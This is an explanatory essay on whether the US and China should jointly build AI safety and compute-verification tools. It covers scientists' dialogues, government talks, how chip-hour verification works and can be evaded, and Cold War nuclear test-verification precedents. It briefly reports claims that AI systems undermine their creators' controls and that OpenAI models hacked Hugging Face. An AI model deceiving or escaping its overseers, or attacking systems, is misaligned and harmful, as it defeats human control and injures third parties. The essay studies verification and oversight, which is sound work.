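# Should rival powers conduct AI safety and verification research together, or only share results?

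## What the scientists proposed and what joint research means

Scientists from the United States and China, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence, have asked governments to cooperate on AI safety, which means keeping AI systems from causing grave harm. They also asked governments to fund worldwide research on checking whether safety claims are true. Supporters of strict export controls, which legally limit sending goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, respond that working with China would give it technology and weaken the American lead.

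### The dialogues

The scientists' requests come mainly from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Four computer scientists founded it in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings, and there have been five so far, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

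At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, the participants asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", things that no AI system should ever do, such as copying itself without human approval. They published these as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They met again in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. In London in April 2026, they warned states that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

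Diplomats use the term Track II for meetings like this one, where unofficial experts from rival states talk and often report back to their governments. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the Venice meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons. Both worked in much the same way, with people who had no power to bind a government agreeing on a text and taking it to those who did. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reports in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) that the scientists in Venice spent the second day with policymakers and a former head of state, and planned to submit their statement to policymakers in several countries.

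### What the Venice statement asks for

The Venice participants met to work out how to enforce the red lines from Beijing, as the organisers explained in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Enforcement raises the problem of verification, because a government has little reason to respect a red line if it can't tell whether its rival does.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity". The two countries could go on competing to build the most capable systems, and their researchers would treat safety as a separate matter. (Whether anyone can separate the two so cleanly is a large part of what the supporters of export controls dispute.)

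The signatories then proposed emergency agreements between national safety authorities, a rule that developers must make a convincing case that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it, and a programme of "independent global AI safety and verification research". Researchers around the world would carry out the research, and a wide range of governments and philanthropists would pay for it through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. The funds would grow to equal a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development, though the signatories did not specify what fraction.

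The money would fund basic safety research and verification methods that protect privacy by revealing as little as possible beyond whether a claim is true. States would first use these methods to check that developers' test results are genuine and that their promised safeguards are in place. Later, states might use them to check each other's claims, such as a declaration about a large training run, the long computation in which a model learns. The signatories expected the tools to include outside audits, record-keeping software, and mechanisms on the AI chips.

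In the sentence that matters most for joint research, the signatories wrote that, for the sake of global trust, it will be important to have "international collaborations developing and stress-testing verification ...". Stress-testing a method means attacking it to see whether it breaks.

The Venice text does not mention the United States, China or a joint laboratory between them. Nor does it specify where collaborators would work, who would own their code or whose chips they would use. The signatories tied the word "independent" to research having many funders and being done in many countries. A dozen national teams could satisfy almost all of the proposal by drawing on a common fund, without ever exchanging engineers. The exception is the sentence about collaborations, which a project between Canada and Singapore would satisfy.

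The official Chinese translation, published by Tsinghua AIR, goes a little further. It renders "international collaborations" as 跨国联合开发, "transnational joint development", which is a plainer request to build the tools together. Neither version specifies which nations should do so.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 is mostly about AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. Its signatories asked developers to give safety assurances and states to commit to verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted investment in systems that are "safe by design", meaning that safety is built in from the start. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, found that much of it echoed earlier statements. The new element was its urgency,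 as the signatories wrote that some existing systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

None of those requests is for Chinese and Western researchers to share a project. Red lines that others can verify require verification methods, but a coordinating body could set a standard and let each country build its own tools to meet it.

In London the signatories did name the two countries. The full text, published by Zhang's institute in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), gives leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", a special responsibility for coordination. But the signatories called for looser cooperation than in Venice. Each jurisdiction should develop *domestic* capacity to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and governments should set up ways to share signs of AI-enabled cyber threats across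 borders. The Chinese text again goes further towards joint work. In the English, states "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese they promise to make those efforts together. So the evidence that scientists have called for joint research is mainly one sentence in the Venice statement.

### Who signed

Some of the signatories have a commercial stake in the AI race. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list kept by FAR.AI, the Safe AI Forum's original parent organisation. Zhipu's chief scientist and a researcher from the American company Anthropic signed in Venice. In Shanghai, Concordia AI reported, the signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI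 Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

Other signatories are close to the Chinese state. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the statements in Ditchley, Beijing and Venice. Research scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the one in Shanghai.

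No government has signed these proposals. The Venice signatories include no serving American or Chinese officials and nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. The signatures are decent evidence that senior scientists on both sides would take part in joint research, but much weaker evidence that their employers or export licensing offices would let them.

### Four ways to cooperate

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a communiqué to a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides it into *coordination* and *collaboration*. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them "independently and in parallel". In collaboration, they pursue the goals jointly. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars don't agree on how to use these terms.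 They also have a stake in the question, since Bengio is a co-author and others work at the Safe AI Forum, but the distinction holds up whether or not one accepts the proposals.

This classification is still a bit coarse for deciding what rivals should do together. Sharing results needs its own category, because a country can hand over its findings without agreeing on any goal. "Collaboration" also covers both testing a tool and building one, which expose quite different things to the other side.

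| Form | What the two sides do | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Each does its own research and gives the other the findings | Finished findings |
| Coordination | They agree on aims or an agenda, then work separately | Plans and priorities |
| Joint testing | Both try out or attack the same tool or system, whoever built it | Access to the tool, and knowledge of how it fails |
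| Joint development | Both design and build a tool together | Designs, drafts and everyday know-how |

*Joint research* means that people from both sides work on the same project. It takes in joint testing and joint development.

Some real cases fit these categories more easily than others. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they reaffirmed a "shared intent" to guide AI towards good uses. Bucknall and colleagues class this as coordination. It is a minimal form of coordination, because the signatories did not have to do any work together.

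Their example of collaboration is a joint safety research and testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models. Staff from both institutes tested an OpenAI model together, but neither government had built it, so this was joint testing without joint development. The exercise shows that such testing is possible, but the two countries are close allies, so it is weak evidence of whether Washington and Beijing could do it.

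The same split exists with tools, which one country can build and several can then use together. An international network of safety institutes ran a pilot test using Inspect, an evaluation platform from the British institute, and Moonshot, a similar one from Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues point out that neither platform was developed through international cooperation.

Joint research is harder to distinguish from sharing results when one side publishes a tool and the other attacks it. Suppose an American team releases the code for a device that reports how much computing a data centre has done, and a Chinese team downloads it, breaks it and publishes the flaw. Both teams have shared results, but they have had no common project. If they agree beforehand on what would count as a break, and the builders supply test hardware and answer the attackers' questions, that is joint testing. Once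 the attackers start writing repairs that the builders put into the next version, the work has partly become joint development. The boundaries between these forms are not sharp, so a project can cross one without anyone deciding that it should.

Governments are nearer the top of the table for now. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Designing such a system takes some coordination, but once it is running, each side would be sharing information it had gathered alone.

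### Making systems safe and checking claims about them

The Venice signatories put "AI safety and verification research" under one heading and one set of funds. Safety and verification are different kinds of work, and the case for joint research is stronger for one than for the other.

Safety research tries to make AI systems safe: to train a model so that it doesn't deceive its users, say, or to stop it from helping someone build a weapon. Verification research looks for ways to check a claim that a developer or a state has made about its systems or its computing. Bucknall and colleagues borrow an example that shows how narrow the second task can be. Finding out what data a model learned from is an open-ended investigation. A verification problem starts with a particular model, a particular dataset and the claim that the one learned from the other, and it ends with a yes or a no. The claim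 could equally concern the location of a data centre or the amount of computing that went into a training run. (Computer scientists also use "verification" for a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. That is one method here among several.)

A safety technique works for whoever applies it. If an American laboratory publishes a way to make models more honest, a Chinese laboratory can test it on its own models without having to trust the Americans. Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that rivals share their safety results depends on this. A verification tool is different because the other side most needs to believe its output. If Chinese engineers alone built the device that reports on Chinese data centres, American officials would have to wonder whether it had hidden features, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about an American device. Bucknall and colleagues expect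 that developing such tools together would make states trust them more and so be more likely to use them.

Safety and verification research also carry different risks. Some safety methods also make models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used does not make the model more capable, but work on it could reveal details of chips and data centres that a government would rather keep secret.

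Testing can be part of both safety research and verification. When a company measures whether its model can carry out a cyberattack and uses the result to fix the model, that is safety research. When a foreign government has to decide whether to believe the company's score, the same test becomes part of a verification problem. Checking such scores is the first use the Venice signatories had in mind for their new methods. They asked for cooperation on safety in general, but the international collaborations they described would build and attack verification methods specifically.

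Chinese scholars have continued to make the argument since. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article from Tsinghua, Dong urged scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a shared task. They could agree on which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer should produce before deployment, and how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets or a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Agreeing on which capabilities to test is coordination and might take only a few good meetings, but engineers have to design a check that keeps the weights hidden, and someone has to choose those engineers.

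## What rivals already share and where sharing stops

Governments could avoid choosing those engineers at all if each country did its safety research at home and gave the others whatever it found. Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, suggested this in Shanghai in July 2025. According to *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), he reasoned that people cooperate when their interests align, and that no country wants AI to take over from people, so a country that found a good way to prevent it would be happy to tell the rest. Hinton had just signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, so he was not arguing against the scientists who want more cooperation.

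### The case for only sharing

The United States did something like this in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't set off a warhead, and they gave away little, because the locks were simple and revealed almost nothing about the weapons. The Soviets didn't need to trust the Americans, because their own engineers could study a design before deciding whether to use it. But sharing the designs didn't let the Americans check whether the Soviets had fitted the locks.

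The most careful modern version is "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan (2026) describes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each country makes its systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two also warn each other about new threats and share best practices for detecting and limiting dangerous abilities. Sheehan doesn't discuss joint research by name, so it would be wrong to count him as an opponent.

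He acknowledges that sharing is difficult in some areas, where working out how to test for an ability is close to working out how to build it. He would weigh each technique's safety benefit against the capability it adds. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If detailed exchanges looked too risky, the two sides could instead discuss their general approach to testing. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can measure safety techniques that precisely. The hard cases will be those where experts disagree about both numbers.

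Sheehan expects both the United States and China to benefit. American researchers have worked on the safety of the most advanced models for longer, but China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models, and its researchers may well make the next breakthrough in testing.

None of this depends on trust. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans can't just take their word for it, but over the course of a dialogue it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That helps the Americans judge the officials' understanding, but it wouldn't show whether a particular Chinese model had passed its tests. Sheehan accepts that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

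MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose something similar for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's restraint, and export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander go further on the security of models that anyone can download and modify, which they call an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from "a collaborative approach".

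Sharing only results also has practical advantages. A government can read a finding before it leaves the country, which isn't possible with an engineer's casual conversation. Two teams that work separately are also less likely to have the same blind spots.

### Reports and research agendas

Scientists from both countries already share much of what they know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), surveys the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The United States backed the first edition but not this one.

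American experts took part even though the American government was not on the panel. Stuart Russell served as a senior adviser, as did Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developers.

A government commits itself to little by nominating a panel member. The panel gave only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues had full control of the text, in which they summarised research others had already done and made no policy recommendations. People from both countries worked on one document but ran no experiments together, so this is closer to sharing results than to joint research.

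In May 2026, Singapore brought researchers together to agree on which safety problems most need work. The resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Two contributors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, but none came from an American government agency. All of them took part as individuals.

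Casper and Mindermann build on an idea from Bucknall and colleagues, "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information on which competitors can collaborate with little risk to themselves. They place certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification mechanisms in this category. They compare such collaboration to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about aviation safety. The comparison is slightly optimistic, since regulators can ground either company's aircraft and nobody has that power over both American and Chinese AI developers.

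The contributors also list hardware mechanisms for proving that a company or state is keeping a commitment, similar to those the Venice signatories wanted. People from the leading developers on both sides have therefore helped write an agenda that includes verification tools, but it does not fund or assign anyone to build them.

Academics in the two countries also write ordinary papers together. This is fully joint research, and it doesn't require a summit. But a joint paper on how models reason, for example, doesn't give either government a way to check what the other is doing.

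### Testing without China

Governments have developed joint testing in a group that excludes China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 to share research and build common practices for testing advanced systems. China was excluded from the founding membership, which MacCarthy and Schonander call unfortunate, and its officials therefore gained no experience with Inspect or Moonshot from the network's pilot test.

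Sharing also tends to stop at access to the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their systems, and by July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, none of the participants was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander think access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they agree with industry analyst Paul Triolo that the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

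Chinese developers publish almost all their models for anyone to download, and at least one Western company has benefited. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, whose safeguards blocked the attempt, and had then fought off the attack with an open model from China. Nobody had to negotiate this cooperation, but the Chinese developer had shared a model, not a safety finding.

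### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024, and Americans and Chinese describe the meeting differently. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

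Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes Geneva as a cautious but meaningful step rather than a failure. He writes in his chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, that the meeting made AI a regular item in government talks. The two accounts also disagree about the meeting's subject. The Americans write that it focused on military uses of AI, while Sun writes that it dealt with the technology's risks and its global governance. These differences make it hard to draw a firm lesson from the meeting.

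Six months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a model for later understandings. Each side had already decided that the restraint was in its own interest, so they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it.

Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had at first confirmed the agreement only informally.

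One obstacle was that neither government had an obvious person to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices involved in governing advanced AI, none of them clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with rivals, and describes a similar problem in China. In the end, two economic officials, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, met in New York in September. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, so it evidently didn't count the earlier talks in Geneva.

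The summit that followed in Washington confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council said in almost the same words that the two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up the channel; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

Lim and Kok quote Sun's argument that the channel could work without strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to admit that they share vulnerabilities. They also recall a discouraging precedent from 1999, when US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As of 17 November 2026, public statements still did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due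 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic guardrails. Bessent gave the most specific account, telling an interviewer that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise is also extremely hard to verify from outside, because it concerns what happens inside a military command.

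### What each government wants

Trump's public position is that AI needs few new rules. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before meeting Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Roytburg observes that Trump's Treasury Secretary was proposing the incident channel in the same week.

Bessent's own remarks are probably a better guide to what American officials will do. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wants American laboratories to keep their lead. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

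Xi has asked for more cooperation, at least in words. In Shenzhen he called for "communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He also wants looser chip controls. Meanwhile, in July 2026 China launched its own coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

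China's goals for the bilateral talks are less clear. A CISS commentary complains that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of it.

Bessent offered to share results, and Xi's wording went no further than coordination. Neither proposed that American and Chinese engineers work on anything together.

### Common words and the missing tool

The longest-running exchange in this record is a series of unofficial (Track II) talks between CISS and Brookings on AI and international security. The two have held 14 rounds since October 2019. Xiao and colleagues report that the talks led to three reports on AI terminology.

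The governments need that help, even if it seems a small return on seven years of meetings. In their nearly identical September announcements, the State Council wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system far beyond human ability, so an official who received an alert about an "SI incident" might not know which meaning was intended. "Verification" is also ambiguous, because the Singapore Consensus uses the word in the engineers' sense and an arms-control negotiator would not.

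The Track II talks have helped with vocabulary, and the Singapore meeting produced a list of priorities. The International AI Safety Report gives officials in both capitals the same summary of the risks, and the incident channel could carry warnings once someone staffs it. None of these has produced a tool that both governments would trust to check each other's claims. The closest candidates are the testing platforms that Britain and Singapore built, but the two rivals have not adopted either for that purpose.

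This is weak evidence that sharing could never lead to such a tool, because the official dialogue is only months old and neither government appears to have asked anyone to build one. But it does show how little the present arrangements could settle. If Beijing announced that its most capable model had passed every test for help with biological weapons, American officials could use the dialogue to ask how the tests worked, though the answer would come from the same people who made the claim.

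## The argument for building verification tools together

American officials wouldn't have to take that answer on faith if they had a tool for checking the claim themselves. The scientists who met in Venice wanted people from several countries to develop and attack such tools together. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Rivals will accept limits on AI only if each can check that the other is complying.
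2. Neither will rely on a checking tool that the other built alone, because it might leak secrets or contain a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to falsify its readings.
3. Working on the tool together removes that distrust.
4. The tools will take years to develop, so the work has to start before there is any agreement to check.

If limits need checking and the tools will take years to develop, there is good reason to fund the research at home. The case for inviting the other side's engineers also depends on the two premises about distrust.

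### How a check could work

The fullest accounts of how to verify AI agreements are *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report by Scher and Thiergart. Both focus on computing because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are easier to track than ideas.

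Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used in any one training run. Inspectors would start by locating the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or they could verify roughly where each chip is from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

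The next step is to account for the chips' time. Each data centre logs what its chips did, and the operator tries to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to hide a forbidden run. Inspectors can compare the log with readings from power meters and from network taps, which copy the data passing between chips.

Because a log can be false, the inspectors then pick some of its entries at random and rerun the same code on the same data. If the log is accurate, they should get the recorded results. To keep the code and data confidential, they do this in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have physically secured. Ideally, the inspectors learn only whether the results match.

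Scher and Thiergart describe a similar way to check a test score, such as one showing that a model can't help with biological weapons. The test would run in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and the inspectors would confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses. This would show them only that the score was genuine. The test might still measure the danger poorly, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature.

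### An invented example

Imagine that a country declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips are never fully busy, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this on average. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The operator's log divides this work into 10,000 equal segments. Suppose that 5 per cent of them are false and conceal about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations of forbidden work. If inspectors re-run 60 segments chosen at random, the chance that all 60 are accurate is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment.

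This takes fairly little compute, as the inspectors repeat only 0.6 per cent of the work. A trusted cluster of 100 similar chips could do it in 54 days. But small violations are harder to catch. If only 1 per cent of the segments were false, 60 re-runs would have just a 45 per cent chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need about 300 to get back to 95 per cent.

### Where the check breaks

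The calculation covers only the chips the country has declared. Another 1,000 chips in a secret building could perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in the same 90 days, twice as many as the false segments concealed, and re-running the declared work would not reveal those chips. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

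Honest work also doesn't always reproduce exactly, because chips can round and add numbers in a different order each time. If 1 per cent of honest segments failed to match for this reason, inspectors who re-ran 60 segments would wrongly accuse an honest operator 45 per cent of the time. They could tolerate small differences, but a cheat could exploit the tolerance. The problems that Baker and colleagues say still need research include how to detect code and data designed to fool a re-run.

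The sensors are vulnerable as well. Training a model usually draws power in a different pattern from running a finished one, but an operator could tamper with the meter or disguise one pattern as the other. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers it an open question whether power readings would still be useful against deliberate deception. Anyone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to report its location could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

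Both sides would therefore have to trust the taps, the meters, the trusted cluster, the software that compares the results, and the way inspectors choose their samples. To avoid depending on any single device, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, network taps, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The last three rely on people and need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

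Engineers have started to build some of the hardware. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the company is developing a pilot system that re-runs work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps attached. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes what it finds, including failures. This is the developers' own account, and one rack holds far fewer than 10,000 chips. The Institute for Progress finds that none of the main technologies is mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

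### Whether limits need checks

Baker and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing out that a state could fall behind if it held back alone. This argument is persuasive for limits that require a sacrifice, such as a cap on training, but less so for limits that each side would observe anyway, such as the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, which included no checks.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that the United States might not need an agreement. If strict export controls and very good security preserved its lead, it could regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. The Institute for Progress estimates that lead at about eight months and thinks better policy might extend it to more than two years, but warns that China could erase it by stealing a model's weights.

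The Cold War record is mixed. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), or Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test any weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. The United States didn't ratify it until 1990. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American weapons scientists, Siegfried Hecker recalls that the Americans had kept to the limit anyway and that the Soviets claimed to have done the same. But each side accused the other of cheating, and about 160 of these accusations were on file in Geneva. So rivals can live with a limit they can't check well, though uneasily.

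### The nuclear tests of 1988

The two governments disagreed about how to measure the force of an explosion. The Soviets wanted to estimate it from seismic measurements of the ground's movement. The Americans preferred a system called CORRTEX, in which engineers drill a second hole near the bomb and run a cable down it. The speed of the shock wave along the cable shows how powerful the explosion was. The Americans considered this more accurate, but it meant letting foreigners put a cable close to a secret weapon.

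The United States and the Soviet Union tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions. They had worried that their different models of how shock waves travel through rock would give conflicting answers, but their first results from the rock in Nevada agreed closely. They exchanged cable data after each explosion, and Los Alamos Science reports that the estimates again agreed well.

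Each side brought its own equipment. The Soviets let the Americans drill at Semipalatinsk with an American rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. In Nevada the Soviets had their own instrument trailer. Viktor Mikhailov, who led their technical group, also sent two oscilloscopes that fell outside the agreed rules because they were fast enough to record classified details of the bomb. Don Eilers, one of the Americans, thought Mikhailov had sent them just to show that the Soviets had good technology.

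An unofficial test that April had worked the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* describes how Soviet scientists brought their own seismic monitors to the Nevada desert to record a set of chemical explosions.

Joint development came after this joint testing and was much narrower. While diplomats negotiated the rules for routine inspections, American and Soviet specialists designed and built "anti-intrusiveness devices" together. These protected the host's secrets by blocking any signal in the inspectors' cables that was unrelated to the force of the explosion. Each side continued to build its own measuring instruments.

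They kept this division in the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. If one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with cables, seismic instruments or both. The inspectors delivered two identical sets of the main cable equipment. The host chose which set they would use and could take the other away to examine for up to 30 days. Because the inspectors didn't know which set the host would choose, they couldn't safely hide anything in either. The host supplied the anti-intrusiveness devices from types that both sides had approved, and neither side could touch them unless the other was watching. The two countries applied these rules to three American tests.

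The premise that neither side will rely on a tool the other built alone is too broad. The Soviets let American instruments measure Soviet bombs once they could inspect a copy, and the Americans did the same in return. Neither side had to trust a reading from an instrument built by the country it was inspecting.

Joint work did not remove distrust. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet participant, who remembered that "both sides developed a level of trust in each other". But two years after the experiment, the two governments agreed on seals, escorts and duplicate equipment to guard against cheating. The experiment helped them find a way to get a believable measurement without trusting each other.

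It is harder to tell how much the experiment contributed to the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification. But the James Martin Center describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, and that thaw might have produced a ratified treaty anyway. In a statement on the day of the first explosion, the White House said it hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviets accepted it and also kept the seismic method.

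The two-set rule would be harder to apply to AI. A Soviet technician could cut up a cable and see what was in it, but a monitoring device for a data centre contains chips with a vast number of microscopic parts. According to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of how to scan a chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Until someone does, a host who takes the spare device apart will learn much less than the Soviets did.

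### What satellites can check

Rivals have also verified treaties without working together. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles, and each checked the other mainly with its own satellites. Neither had to share designs or admit inspectors, but both had to avoid interfering with each other's satellites.

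This worked because satellites can see missile sites and large radars. They can't measure the force of an underground explosion, so each country first relied on seismic stations thousands of kilometres away. American officials doubted that the readings were accurate enough and wanted instruments at the test site.

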